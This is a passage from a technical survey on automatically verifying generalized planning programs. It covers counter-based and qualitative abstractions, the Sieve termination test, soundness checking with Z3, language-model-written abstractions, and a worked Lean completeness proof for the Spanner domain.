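The tools in the previous section accept ordinary Python but don't take the planning domain into account. Planning researchers have built methods that use the domain's actions and can sometimes automatically prove a program complete. These methods are much less general, because some accept only very simple programs and others replace the domain with a simpler model, often just a few counters.

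### Programs that work on counters

Fang and colleagues study problems whose states consist of whole numbers and truth values. All instances of a problem have the same variables and differ only in their starting values. A formula such as "nx > 0 and ny > 0" describes the allowed starting values, so there can be infinitely many instances. The programs combine actions using sequences, if-statements and while-loops.

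Their running example is a problem called TestOn. Block x is in one tower and block y is in another, both with other blocks on top, and the goal is to put x on y. The counters nx and ny give the number of blocks above x and above y, and the truth value onxy records whether x is on y. At the start, nx and ny are positive and onxy is false. There are three actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
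|---|---|---|
| UnstackX | nx > 0 | nx goes down by 1 |
| UnstackY | ny > 0 | ny goes down by 1 |
| StackXOnY | nx = 0, ny = 0, onxy is false | onxy becomes true, ny goes up by 1 |

The program clears both blocks, putting the others aside on the table, and then stacks x on y:

```
while ny ≠ 0: UnstackY
while nx ≠ 0: UnstackX
StackXOnY
```

#### Turning the program into formulas

The method translates a program into formulas called trace axioms, which relate the values before the program runs to the values afterwards. For an action, they contain its precondition, the new values and the values that stay the same. For a sequence, they equate the final values of one part with the starting values of the next. For a loop, they introduce an unknown number of passes, n, and give each variable a separate value for each pass. The first loop of the TestOn program becomes:

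- ny(0) is the value of ny before the loop
- for every k from 0 to n − 1, ny(k) ≠ 0, because the loop continues
- for every k from 0 to n − 1, ny(k) > 0, because UnstackY requires it
- for every k from 0 to n − 1, ny(k + 1) = ny(k) − 1
- ny(n) = 0, because the loop ends

For given starting values, the trace axioms have a solution exactly when the program terminates with an executable plan. A program is therefore goal-reaching if every solution that begins in a valid initial state ends in a goal state.

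To check termination and executability, the method removes everything from the formulas except the starting values, which logicians call forgetting. It forgets a number by requiring only that some suitable number exists. It forgets a truth value by substituting "true" in one copy of the formula and "false" in another, then joining the copies with "or". The resulting condition on the starting values holds for exactly the states from which the program terminates with an executable plan. The last step is to check that every valid initial state meets this condition.

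No procedure can carry out these checks for all programs, because the formulas contain unknown functions such as ny(k). Without such functions, the formulas belong to linear integer arithmetic, which allows addition and comparison of whole numbers but no multiplication of one variable by another. This arithmetic is decidable, and solvers such as Z3 can handle it. Fang and colleagues therefore look for loops simple enough that their results can be written directly as formulas without unknown functions.

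#### The TestOn program step by step

Each pass of the first loop lowers ny by 1, so the counter is at ny − k after k passes and reaches zero after ny passes. If ny started below zero, it would keep falling, so the loop terminates only if ny ≥ 0.

Each pass must also be executable. UnstackY requires a positive counter, so ny − k must be positive for every k from 0 to ny − 1. This is always true, so executability adds no further condition. The whole loop then behaves like a single action that requires ny ≥ 0 and sets ny to 0. The second loop does the same for nx.

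| Part of the program | Condition for terminating with an executable plan | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| first loop | ny ≥ 0 | ny becomes 0 |
| second loop | nx ≥ 0 | nx becomes 0 |
| StackXOnY | nx = 0, ny = 0, onxy is false | onxy becomes true, ny goes up by 1 |
| whole program | nx ≥ 0, ny ≥ 0, onxy is false | onxy becomes true, nx becomes 0, ny becomes 1 |

The method gets the last row by substituting the variables' values after the loops into the condition of StackXOnY. The requirements nx = 0 and ny = 0 both become 0 = 0, which is true. The loops don't change onxy, so it has to be false from the start.

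Two checks remain. Every valid initial state has positive counters and onxy false, so it meets the program's condition. The program makes onxy true, which is the goal. The program is therefore complete for towers of any height.

Without the second loop, the condition for the whole program would be nx = 0, ny ≥ 0 and onxy false. Since nx is positive in every valid initial state, none would meet this condition, and verification would reject the program.

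#### Loops that change several counters

A loop can also change counters that its own condition doesn't mention. Suppose bob is at the gate in Spanner with S working spanners and N loose nuts. An action Tighten requires both numbers to be positive and lowers both by 1. The loop is

```
while N ≠ 0: Tighten
```

The loop runs N times. After k passes, S − k spanners still work, so every pass is executable only if S − k > 0 for every k from 0 to N − 1. The last pass has the strictest condition, S ≥ N. The calculation therefore yields the validity constraint that there must be at least as many spanners as nuts. Someone had to supply this relation as an invariant when the previous section applied k-induction to a similar loop.

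In general, the loop condition must be that some sum of counters and constants is not zero, and only one counter in the sum may change during a pass, by exactly 1. Every truth value must also be the same after a pass as before it. The number of passes is then the absolute value of the sum when the loop starts. If another counter changes by d on each pass, its total change is d times the number of passes.

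#### Results

A tool called RegexSkeleton, not a language model, constructed the programs in the experiment from two to five sample initial states. A conventional planner first finds a plan for each sample. The tool then looks for a repeating pattern that covers all the plans and fills in the loop conditions. The finished program fits its samples, but it isn't guaranteed to work from other initial states.

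Of the 47 problems, 31 had at least one program in the decidable class. Z3 checked each of these programs in less than a second, including one of length 541.

According to the results table, 122 of the 182 programs were in the class, and verification accepted 112 of them. The ten it rejected came from four problems:

| Problem | 2 samples | 3 samples | 4 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
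| Grid | not always terminating and executable | correct | correct | correct |
| Hall-A | misses the goal | misses the goal | misses the goal | correct |
| Childsnack | not always terminating and executable | same | same | same |
| D-Return | outside the class | outside the class | fails all three properties | fails all three properties |

The paper's text and table are inconsistent about Childsnack. According to the text, five samples were enough to get a correct program for 30 problems, all except D-Return. The table marks all four Childsnack programs as failures, which leaves 29.

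All ten rejected programs fit the samples they were built from, so verification found faults that testing on those samples would have missed. But most of the 31 accepted problems are easy, since two samples were enough to produce a correct program for 27 of them. Fourteen of the 31 are also versions of two problems, Barman and NestVar.

#### What the class excludes

The other 16 problems had no program in the class:

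- **Branches.** The programs for Delivery and Gripper contain if-statements.
- **Nested loops.** This excludes Miconic, Rewards, Visitall and six versions of a problem called MNestVar. The tool produced no program for the largest version.
- **Conditional effects.** In four problems, some actions have effects that occur only in certain states.

Nested loops are difficult to check automatically because they can compute products of variables, which linear arithmetic can't express. For example, an inner loop that runs Y times on each of X passes of an outer loop can change a counter by X × Y.

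Spanner is one of the problems whose programs passed every time, but this study formulates it in terms of counters. A proof about these counters applies to the PDDL domain only if they describe that domain correctly, which needs a separate argument.

### Counters known only as zero or positive

Programs with nested loops and branches can be checked automatically if the analysis ignores exact numbers. In qualitative numerical planning, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2011, a program can test only whether a counter is zero or positive. An action can raise or lower a counter by an unspecified amount.

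Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, illustrate this with the task of clearing a block x, whatever the height of the tower above it. The model has one counter, n, for the number of blocks above x, and one truth value, H, for whether the hand holds a block. The goal is n = 0, and two rules reach it:

| Situation | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| H is false, n > 0 | lift a block from above x | H becomes true, n goes down |
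| H is true, n > 0 | put the block aside | H becomes false |

A set of rules like this is called a policy. It assigns an action to each situation, which is defined by the truth values and by whether each counter is zero or positive. With f truth values and c counters, there are at most 2^(f + c) situations, so a computer can represent the policy as a finite graph even though the towers can have any height.

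The analysis uses only one fact about numbers, that a counter which keeps decreasing and never increases must eventually reach zero. Bonet and Geffner prove that a policy solves the problem if and only if every reachable situation has a path to the goal and the policy can't run forever.

#### The Sieve test

A procedure called Sieve tests whether a policy can run forever:

1. Find the groups of situations in which each situation can be reached from every other.
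2. In one of these groups, find a counter that some action lowers and no action raises.
3. Delete the transitions within the group that lower this counter, since they can happen only finitely often.
4. Repeat until the graph has no loops left, in which case the policy terminates, or until there is nothing more to delete, in which case it may run forever.

Bonet and Geffner illustrate this with a nested loop that has two counters, X and Y, and the goal X = 0. If both are positive, the policy lowers Y. If X is positive and Y is zero, it lowers X and raises Y by any amount.

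The graph has a loop between the situation where Y is positive and the one where it is zero. Sieve can't start with Y, because one of the actions raises it. But nothing raises X, so Sieve deletes the transition that lowers X and returns to the loop. In the only loop left, Y falls and nothing raises it, so Sieve deletes the transition that lowers Y as well. No loops remain, so the policy terminates for all starting values. The amount by which Y rises doesn't matter, so Sieve avoids the multiplication that was a problem for linear arithmetic.

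For qualitative problems, Sieve always gives the right answer. It takes time polynomial in the number of situations the policy can reach, though this number can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

#### Steps of exactly one

In most planning domains, an action changes a counter by exactly one, as when lifting a block lowers the number of blocks in a stack. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with a policy that repeats three actions, two that lower a counter X and one that raises it. Sieve doesn't accept this policy, because a single large increase could outweigh both decreases. If every change is exactly one, each round lowers X by one, so the policy always terminates.

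Dong and colleagues therefore add a check on each group that remains after Sieve runs. The check accepts a group that is one simple loop in which some counter goes down more often than it goes up. If any group fails, the procedure returns "unknown". No procedure can always give a correct yes or no, because counters that change by exactly one can simulate any computer program.

If Sieve reports that a policy terminates, that result still holds when counters change in steps of one. More generally, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) states that when counters change by fixed amounts, Sieve is sound but can fail to recognize policies that terminate.

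#### Why Spanner doesn't fit

Ignoring exact numbers also removes information that matters in some domains. In the Spanner loop, a qualitative model records only that there are some working spanners and some loose nuts. After one Tighten action, there may be no working spanners left while some nuts are still loose. The goal can't be reached from that state, so the policy fails the test.

Real instances never reach this situation, because they start with at least as many spanners as nuts. But a qualitative model can't express a relation between two counters. Spanner needs linear arithmetic, while the nested loop above needs the qualitative model, so each method handles a problem that the other doesn't.

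### When a proof about counters applies to the real domain

A qualitative model is an abstraction of a planning domain. To connect the two, someone has to define each counter and truth value using the domain's predicates, and each abstract action as a short program of real actions. When the goal is to clear block x, for example, the counter n is the number of blocks b for which above(b, x) holds, and "lift a block from above x" means taking the top block off the tower that contains x.

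A policy that solves the abstract problem is guaranteed to solve the real instances only if the abstraction is sound, which means, roughly, that it describes them correctly. Cui, Kuang and Liu (2023), in *Automatic Verification for Soundness of Bounded QNP Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, give four conditions that are together enough for soundness when counters change by one:

1. Every valid initial state satisfies the initial condition of the abstract problem.
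2. The precondition of each abstract action holds exactly when its real actions can be carried out.
3. The real actions change the counters and truth values in the way the abstract action specifies.
4. Whenever the abstract goal holds, the real goal holds too.

Suppose that "put the block aside" let the hand put the block on top of any tower, including the one above x. In the abstract model, this action would still leave n unchanged, and Sieve would still find that the policy terminates. But in the real domain, the hand could keep lifting the same block and putting it back forever. The third condition would fail, so the proof about the counter wouldn't apply.

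The second condition would fail in Spanner if the abstract Tighten action required only a loose nut and a spanner in hand. The abstract policy could then tighten every nut with one spanner, but the second real Tighten action would not be applicable.

#### Automatic proofs of soundness

Cui, Kuang and Liu built a tool that turns these conditions into formulas and asks Z3 to prove them. One difficulty is that Z3 can't count objects directly. To show that a counter goes up by exactly one, the tool instead proves three statements:

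- at least one object that didn't count before counts now
- every object that counted before still counts
- no two different objects have newly started to count

The tool also has to handle statements about the state after an action. It uses regression, which rewrites such a statement as one about the state before the action. For example, "block a is on block b after the hand has unstacked c from d" becomes "a is on b now, and either a is not c or b is not d".

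The researchers tried the tool on seven problems, and it proved all seven abstractions sound:

| Problem | Task | Abstract actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearA | clear one block | 2 | 4.2 s |
| OnAB | put block A on block B, from different towers | 4 | 10.2 s |
| Gripper | carry balls from one room to another | 4 | 7.0 s |
| Logistics | carry goods from one place to another with one vehicle | 4 | 6.0 s |
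| GetLast | go through a linked list to the end | 2 | 3.5 s |
| FindA | find one element in a linked list | 2 | 3.5 s |
| Corner | walk to the corner of a grid | 2 | 3.6 s |

These tasks are small. The goal in OnAB is to put one block onto another, while an ordinary Blocksworld instance requires building whole towers. Stein and colleagues likewise say the method succeeds only in simple domains and on restricted sets of instances.

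The tool returns "true" or "unknown", never "unsound". An abstraction may be sound even if Z3 can't prove one of the formulas. One possible reason for a failed proof is that Z3 can't fully express relations such as "above", which follow a chain of any length. The tool gives Z3 weaker facts about these relations, which is safe but can make true statements impossible to prove.

The program that implements an abstract action can't contain a loop, because the tool would then have to prove that the loop terminates. The user also has to supply state constraints, facts that hold in every reachable state, such as that a gripper never holds two balls. The proof assumes these constraints, so if one is wrong, the proved result may not hold.

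The paper's worked example for Gripper contains such a mistake. The robot has two grippers, and the abstract goal as printed is only that no balls are left in the first room. This is already true when the robot has picked up the last balls but hasn't delivered them, so the fourth condition fails. The printed check for the goal doesn't reveal this because it shows that the real goal implies the abstract one, when it should show the reverse.

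One of the printed state constraints is also wrong. It requires, for every ball and every gripper, that the ball is in the first room exactly when it is neither in the second room nor in that gripper. If the left gripper holds a ball, the constraint is false for that ball and the right gripper. A proof that assumes the constraint therefore doesn't cover states where a ball is in only one gripper. Both mistakes are simple to correct. The tested version was probably different, since the results list five counters for Gripper and the example has three.

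#### Verifying Golog programs

The short programs that implement the abstract actions are written in Golog, a language from the 1990s for controlling robots. A Golog program can leave choices open, for example "pick up some ball that is in this room", and whatever runs the program chooses the ball.

Other researchers have verified Golog programs with loops directly, without a counter-based model. One approach automatically searches for loop invariants built from a given set of predicates and uses them to prove partial correctness, which means that if the program terminates, its final state is correct. Termination requires a separate proof.

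### Finding abstractions that come with a guarantee

The soundness tool needs a finished abstraction as input. Other work tries to produce a guarantee together with the program or the abstraction.

Hu and Levesque's one-dimensional problems, which have a computable cutoff, contain only one number that can be arbitrarily large. Clearing a block is one-dimensional because only the height of the tower is unlimited. Hu and De Giacomo proved a simplified bound, which is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 for a program with two internal states and one truth value. Such a program is correct for every tower if it is correct for towers with 0 to 5 blocks above x. TestOn has two towers of unlimited height, so it falls outside this class.

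*A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2011) presents a method for constructing plans with loops. As Stein and colleagues explain, the method computes each plan together with a description of the instances it solves. The user then only has to check whether the description covers the intended instances.

In *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, Bonet et al. (2019) derive first-order formulas from an abstraction that define instances on which it is sound. These formulas can serve as validity constraints, which is useful for abstractions learned from examples because they are otherwise guaranteed to be sound only on those examples. However, the constraints may cover fewer instances than the user wants.

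Dong and colleagues' method constructs the abstraction automatically from a single instance. It puts objects that are interchangeable in that instance into the same "bag" and gives each bag a counter. In their Gripper example, a robot has to swap four white balls in one room with four black balls in another. The white balls are interchangeable, so one counter can record how many of them are still in the first room.

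Dong and colleagues prove that, for a class of domains they call proper baggable domains, a policy solves the abstract problem under this abstraction exactly when its translation solves the real one. The guarantee covers instances with the same bags but different numbers of objects in them. This would be a serious restriction in Spanner, where spanners at the same location are interchangeable but the locations along the corridor are not, because each has its own place in the order. Even if Spanner met the other conditions, the guarantee would cover any number of spanners but only one length of corridor.

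#### Abstractions written by language models

A language model can also write the abstraction. Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, give a model the domain and some training instances. They ask it to define counters and truth values, then abstract actions, an initial condition and a goal. An automatic debugging loop then makes four checks:

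1. A solver looks for a policy for the abstract problem.
2. The policy runs on the abstract version of each training instance.
3. A search looks for real actions that match each step.
4. The search checks that these actions reach the real goal.

If a check fails, the model receives a description of the error and revises the abstraction. The tests covered four model families (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) and seven domains. With this debugging, some of the models produced useful abstractions, and the method worked in most of the domains.

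But the loop checks soundness only on the training instances, and soundness for all instances requires a proof. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) includes a theorem that reduces this proof to showing that certain properties follow logically from the description of the real domain. A natural next step would be to have a language model propose the abstraction and a soundness checker, like the one Cui, Kuang and Liu built, check it. A wrong abstraction would then waste time but couldn't lead to a false guarantee, as long as the state constraints were correct.

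### Could these methods check a language model's Python?

Some Python programs have a suitable structure. The Ferry program from the section on testing delivers one car at a time. It contains branches, because the boat sails only if it isn't already in the right place, so it falls outside the class of Fang and colleagues. But an abstraction can hide these branches inside one action. Let N be the number of cars not yet at their destination, and let "deliver" stand for collecting one of these cars and taking it where it should go. The program becomes

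```
while N ≠ 0: deliver
```

where "deliver" requires an empty ferry and N > 0, lowers N by one and leaves the ferry empty again. This loop is in the decidable class. Proving the abstraction sound means checking that a delivery is always possible and that it moves no other car, which is the same argument that gave this program its cutoff. The real actions behind "deliver" need no loop, so the soundness tool could probably handle them.

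The proof would be about this loop, not the Python code. For instance, the abstraction doesn't contain object names, so the proof would not show that the Ferry program recognises cars by the first letter of their names. Someone would still have to reason about the Python program's strings, sets and dictionaries to prove that it does the same as the abstract program.

It would be easier to discard the Python and run the abstract program with a small interpreter that carries out each abstract action. The interpreter would have to be correct, but it could be the same for every domain. A language model could also write in the restricted form directly, as in the experiments of Cui, Xia and colleagues, so that no one has to translate from Python.

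Many programs would still be hard to bring into this form. The first phase of DeepSeek's Blocksworld program, which puts every block on the table, is easy because it is like clearing a block, with a counter for the blocks not yet on the table. The second phase builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Each block the program places lowers a counter of misplaced blocks, so termination is easy to prove. But soundness requires a proof that, as long as any block is misplaced, at least one misplaced block has its final support already in position. This is true because every goal tower is finite and has a bottom block, but the soundness tool relies on first-order logic, which can't express finiteness. A proof assistant can prove the claim by induction on the height of the tower.

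## A completeness proof worked through for the Spanner domain

In a proof assistant, people and language models can reason about a planning program itself instead of a model made of counters. Stein and colleagues print the 99-line Lean program that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for Spanner. GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote a completeness proof, with 46 definitions and lemmas of its own, that Lean accepted. In ordinary prose, five lemmas are enough to show why the program works.

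### The program

With loops in place of Lean's recursive functions, the program is:

```
solve(s, g):
    bob = the first man in the object list
    l = bob's location
    budget = the number of objects

    repeat:
        for each object x in the list:
            if x is a working spanner at l: pick up x
        next = the first object in the list with link(l, next)
        if there is no such object, or the budget is 0: leave the loop
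        walk from l to next
        l = next, and lower the budget by 1

    for each object n in the list:
        if n is a loose nut:
            sp = the first working spanner in the list that bob carries
            if there is one: tighten n with sp at l

    return all the actions in order
```

A working spanner is one for which `useable` holds. The object list contains every object in the instance, so the loops over it also visit locations and people but do nothing with them.

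Lean requires every ordinary function to terminate, and a function that follows links could loop forever. The budget prevents this because the function lowers it with each walk and stops at zero, so termination is settled before the proof begins. The budget also adds a way to fail, because the program could use it up before bob reaches the gate.

The program never looks up the nuts' locations or reads the goal `g`. It can be complete only because the validity constraints fix both.

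### The constraints

Stein and colleagues print five constraints as examples: every link connects two locations, no location is reachable from itself, there are at least as many spanners as nuts, every nut starts loose, and the goal requires every nut to be tight. The proof also needs the following:

- there is one man, and he starts at exactly one location
- each location has at most one onward link
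- every spanner works at the start and lies at bob's starting location or further along his path
- all nuts are at the gate, which is on bob's path and has no onward link
- the goal requires nothing apart from tight nuts
- the object list contains every object exactly once, and no object belongs to two of the types man, spanner, nut and location

The last condition holds for every instance converted from a PDDL file, but it has to be stated because the completeness theorem covers all Lean states, including some that no PDDL file could produce. In Lean, each type is a yes-or-no function on numbers, so without this condition bob could be both a man and a working spanner. The program would then make him pick himself up. Picking something up deletes its location, so bob would have no location and his first walk would not be applicable.

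Repeated entries would also cause a problem, because the constraint on the number of spanners counts entries in the object list, so a spanner listed twice would count as two.

### The proof

The proof uses induction, which means proving a claim for the first case and then showing that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. The first claim proved this way is that the program's copy of the state always matches the true state. The program applies each action to its copy using the same Lean function that the theorem uses to compute the final state. The copy and the true state start out equal, and each action changes both in the same way, so they stay equal. The Python program for Logistics in an earlier section updated its record with its own code instead, and its record of a truck became wrong.

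The proof can also treat the walk to the gate and the tightening separately. A two-part plan is executable exactly when the first part is executable from the initial state and the second is executable from the state where the first ends.

#### Lemma 1: every action is applicable, provided bob stops where the nuts are

Bob can pick up a spanner only if they are at the same location. The program checks that the spanner is at `l` just before it adds the pickup action. Bob is at `l` too, because he starts there and each walk takes him to the new `l`. A pickup doesn't change his location, because it changes only the location of a spanner and the constraints require that bob isn't a spanner.

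A walk requires a link, and both ends of the link must be locations. The program checks that the link exists but not that the object at the other end is a location. The constraint that every link connects two locations guarantees that it is.

To tighten a nut, bob needs a working spanner, the nut must be loose, and bob and the nut must both be at `l`. The program checks the first two conditions but not the nut's location. Tightening is therefore applicable only if the walk ends at the gate, which the next lemma addresses.

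#### Lemma 2: bob reaches the gate before the budget runs out

This lemma needs a ranking function for the walk. For a location l, let r(l) be the number of locations bob can reach from l by following one or more links.

Suppose he walks from l to l′. He could already reach from l everything that he can reach from l′. He could also reach l′ itself from l, but he can't reach l′ from l′, because no location is reachable from itself. Therefore

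r(l′) ≤ r(l) − 1

At the start, r is at most the number of locations minus one, since bob's starting location doesn't count. The budget starts at the total number of objects, so it is larger than r. Each walk lowers the budget by one and r by at least one, so the budget stays larger than r. Since r can't be negative, the budget never reaches zero, so bob can stop walking only at a location with no onward link.

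Each location has at most one onward link, so bob has only one possible route. The gate is on that route and has no onward link, so he stops there. This also completes Lemma 1, because all the nuts are at the gate.

#### Lemma 3: bob arrives with every spanner

The invariant for the walk is that each spanner is carried by bob, at his current location, or somewhere ahead of him. It holds at the start because of the constraint on where the spanners lie.

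At each location, the program goes through the whole object list. By induction on k, after it has processed the first k objects, none of the spanners among them is still at that location. After the full list, bob has picked up every spanner there, so every spanner he isn't carrying is ahead of him. He then takes the only onward link, so each of those spanners is now at his new location or still ahead. He cannot drop a spanner, and walking and picking up spanners don't make one unusable.

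Nothing is ahead of bob at the gate, so once the program has gone through the list there too, bob carries every spanner, and all of them are still usable.

#### Lemma 4: there is a working spanner for every loose nut

The proof has to show that bob has a working spanner each time the program comes to a loose nut. Let U be the number of working spanners that bob carries and N the number of loose nuts. The invariant is the same one that k-induction needed for a similar loop:

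U ≥ N

When the tightening begins, U is the total number of spanners (by Lemma 3) and N is the total number of nuts. The invariant is true at this point because the constraint requires at least as many spanners as nuts. Each tightening lowers both U and N by one, so the invariant remains true.

Whenever the program reaches a loose nut, N is at least 1, so U is at least 1 and the search for a spanner succeeds. The program therefore never skips a loose nut on valid instances. It contains code for that case only because Lean requires the program to define a result even when the search finds nothing.

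#### Lemma 5: the final state satisfies the goal

Every nut starts loose, and the program goes through the whole object list and tightens each loose nut. No action loosens a nut, so by induction over the list, every nut among the first k objects is tight after the program has processed them. At the end of the list, every nut is tight, which is all the goal requires.

"Every nut is loose" is a constraint on initial states but not an invariant, because the first tightening makes it false. Stein and colleagues therefore add the condition that every nut is tight or loose, which holds in every reachable state. A separate lemma for each action schema shows that the action preserves all the invariants, and induction on plan length extends this to any executable plan.

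The printed constraint requires the goal to include every nut, but it matters to this proof only because it excludes goals that require a nut not to be tight. A program that tightens all the nuts also satisfies a goal that includes only some of them. The proof also depends on the goal requiring nothing else. Grundke and colleagues point out that, in planning domains generally, a rule that every goal must imply some condition still allows arbitrary additional requirements. The full list of constraints presumably rules these out for Spanner, since the theorem would otherwise be false.

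### Two spanners and two nuts

The instance with bob, two spanners, two nuts and four locations has nine objects, so the budget starts at 9. In the Lean version that Stein and colleagues print, bob is object 0, followed by the spanners, the nuts, location1, location2, the shed and the gate. The program returns the same seven actions as the plan at the beginning.

| Action | Budget | Locations ahead (r) | Spanners not yet picked up | Working spanners carried (U) | Loose nuts (N) |
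|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start in the shed | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| walk to location1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| pick up spanner2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| walk to location2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| pick up spanner1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| walk to the gate | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| tighten nut1 with spanner1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tighten nut2 with spanner2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inequality U ≥ N is false for the first four rows and becomes true only when bob picks up his second spanner, so it is an invariant of the tightening loop but not of the whole plan. Throughout the plan, the number of working spanners that bob carries, plus the number at his location or ahead of him, is at least the number of loose nuts. If bob walks past location1 without picking up spanner2, this sum drops to one while two nuts are still loose. This second inequality therefore fails as soon as he makes the mistake,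 several actions before he gets stuck at the gate.

*Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2022) gives a pen-and-paper proof for the same domain. Its method learns a sketch, a short list of rules that define which changes count as progress. A planner searches for the nearest state that makes progress, moves there and searches again. The only rule in the Spanner sketch is to lower the number of spanners not yet picked up plus the number of loose nuts. In the table, this sum falls from 4 to 0.

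The sum never rises, so the planner can make progress only finitely often. Drexler and colleagues also have to show that bob leaves no spanner behind, because their planner doesn't follow a fixed loop. Picking up a spanner at his current location takes one action, while walking on to tighten a nut takes at least two, so picking up the spanner is always the nearest progress. The method learned this rule from a single instance with 74 states, and the planner then solved all 30 test instances, while the conventional planners LAMA and Dual-BFWS solved none.

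### Dropping the constraints

Each row of the next table changes the same instance so that it breaks a constraint.

| Constraint dropped | Change to the instance | Result | Does a correct plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most one onward link | a dead-end siding off location1 | bob may walk into the siding | yes |
| no cycles, and at most one onward link | every link also runs backwards | the budget runs out before the gate | yes |
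| no onward link from the gate | a link from the gate to a yard | bob walks past the gate | yes |
| at least as many spanners as nuts | no spanner2 | nut2 stays loose | no |
| every spanner works at the start | spanner1 is already worn out | nut2 stays loose | no |
| no spanner behind bob | bob starts at location2 | nut2 stays loose | no |
| nothing else in the goal | no nut2, and spanner1 must still work at the end | bob uses spanner1 | yes |

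In the rows where no correct plan exists, no program could be complete without the constraint. In the other rows, the program fails on an instance that a better one could solve.

#### A branching path

In the siding example, location1 has two onward links, and the program takes whichever destination comes first in the object list. If location2 comes first, bob walks there and the plan is correct. If the siding comes first, he carries spanner2 into the siding, which has no onward link. The program then adds an action that tightens nut1 from the siding, which isn't applicable because nut1 is at the gate.

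Whether this program solves the instance therefore depends on the order in which the objects are listed. A test generator that always lists sidings last would never expose the fault. Stein, Hodel and colleagues tested their Python programs on four random orderings of each instance, and that method would have a good chance of exposing it.

#### Two-way links

The program fails if every link is made two-way, even though this makes the task easier for a person, since bob could go back for a spanner he had missed. At location2, bob can now walk to either location1 or the gate, and location1 comes first in the object list. At location1, location2 comes before the shed. Bob therefore walks back and forth between the two locations until, after nine walks, the budget is zero.

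He ends up at location1 with both spanners. The plan's twelfth action, tightening nut1 from there, is the first that isn't applicable. Lean would still accept the program as terminating, since it checks only that the budget falls. Lemma 2 requires the absence of cycles to show that the program stops at the gate, not just that it stops.

#### Too few spanners

With one spanner and two nuts, the invariant U ≥ N is false when tightening begins, and the program silently skips nut2. The program still type-checks and terminates, and every action it returns is applicable, so only checking the final state reveals the fault.

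The constraint on numbers alone doesn't prevent this. In the row where spanner1 is worn out, there are two spanners for two nuts, but only one of them works. If bob starts at location2, with spanner2 behind him, he can again use only one. The constraint that no spanner lies behind bob is stricter than necessary, because the program needs only as many working spanners at bob's location or ahead of him as there are loose nuts. If there were a third spanner at location2, bob could start there, leave spanner2 behind and still tighten both nuts.

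#### A different goal

Suppose there is only one nut, and the goal is to tighten it and still have spanner1 in working order. Bob could do this by using spanner2. The program doesn't read the goal, so it picks the first working spanner in the object list, which is spanner1, and the plan fails. If spanner2 were listed first, the plan would succeed by luck.

In the Spanner domain, a program can reasonably ignore the goal, because valid goals differ only in which nuts exist, and the initial state already contains that information. In Blocksworld, two valid instances can have the same initial state but require different towers, so no complete program can ignore the goal.

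#### The same name for a different domain

Domains called "Spanner" can have different constraints. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes a version with nuts at various locations and spanners that last for one or two uses. The Lean program wouldn't run on that version unchanged because the predicates differ. Even in the original domain, moving nut1 to location2 would break the program, because it moves bob to the gate and tries to tighten every nut from there.

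### What carries over to other domains

Many planning programs achieve their goals one after another in a loop, and their completeness proofs usually have the same three parts.

The first is induction over the list of goals, which shows that after k passes the first k goals are true. This works only if later actions don't undo earlier goals. Spanner meets this condition because no action loosens a nut. In Miconic, where a lift carries passengers, Drexler and colleagues use the similar fact that a passenger who has reached the right floor stays served. In Blocksworld, an action can undo a goal, so the order matters. The DeepSeek program described earlier builds towers from the bottom up and never has to move a block that is already in its final place.

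The second is an invariant that keeps the remaining goals achievable. In Childsnack, for example, children with a gluten allergy can eat only gluten-free sandwiches. Serving one of these sandwiches to a child without the allergy achieves a goal, but may leave too few gluten-free ingredients for a child who needs them. In the sketch that Drexler and colleagues analyse, serving other children counts as progress only once every child with the allergy has a sandwich. That order keeps enough gluten-free ingredients for the children with the allergy, just as picking up every spanner keeps bob from running out at the gate.

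The third is a measure that bounds each loop. For a loop over a fixed list, the obvious measure is the number of items left. In the Spanner program, only the walk along the links needed a separate argument. Programs that search for a route in a road network with cycles need a different measure, such as the number of unvisited locations.

The invariant is often the hardest of the three to find. The loops suggest what to do induction on and what to count, but no line of the Spanner program compares the number of spanners with the number of nuts.

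## Proofs written by language models

A completeness argument like the one for Spanner takes a page or two of prose, but a Lean proof must include every step, and few people could write such a proof for each new domain. Stein and colleagues had a language model write the proofs. In September 2026, they reported planning programs with machine-checked completeness proofs in 12 of 13 benchmark domains. Earlier automatic proofs had covered only small tasks, such as clearing one block, and simple domains like Gripper.

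### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that treats a proof as a kind of program. Every value in Lean has a type. For example, `solve` has the type of functions that take a state and a goal and return a list of actions. A statement such as "every nut is tight" is also a type, and its values are the proofs of that statement. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Proving the completeness theorem therefore means writing a function that takes a state, a goal and proofs that both are valid, and returns a proof that the plan from `solve` is correct.

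Such functions are long and tedious to write directly. People and language models write tactics instead, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", and Lean builds the proof from them. One lemma in the pipeline states that running two plans joined together leads to the same state as running one after the other. In words, its tactics are:

```
use induction on the first plan
    if it is empty: simplify
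    if it is an action followed by a shorter plan:
        simplify, using the claim for the shorter plan
```

The kernel then checks that the finished proof has the type the theorem requires. Tactics can be complicated and may contain bugs, but the kernel normally rejects the proof a faulty tactic produces.

### From the domain file to the theorem

The user supplies a PDDL domain file, the validity constraints and a list of invariants. The pipeline also starts with a strategy in pseudocode. It has five steps:

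1. A conventional program converts the domain file into Lean.
2. GPT-5.6-Sol writes the planning program `solve`.
3. Another conventional program writes helper lemmas about the actions.
4. GPT-5.6-Sol proves that every action turns a valid state into a valid state.
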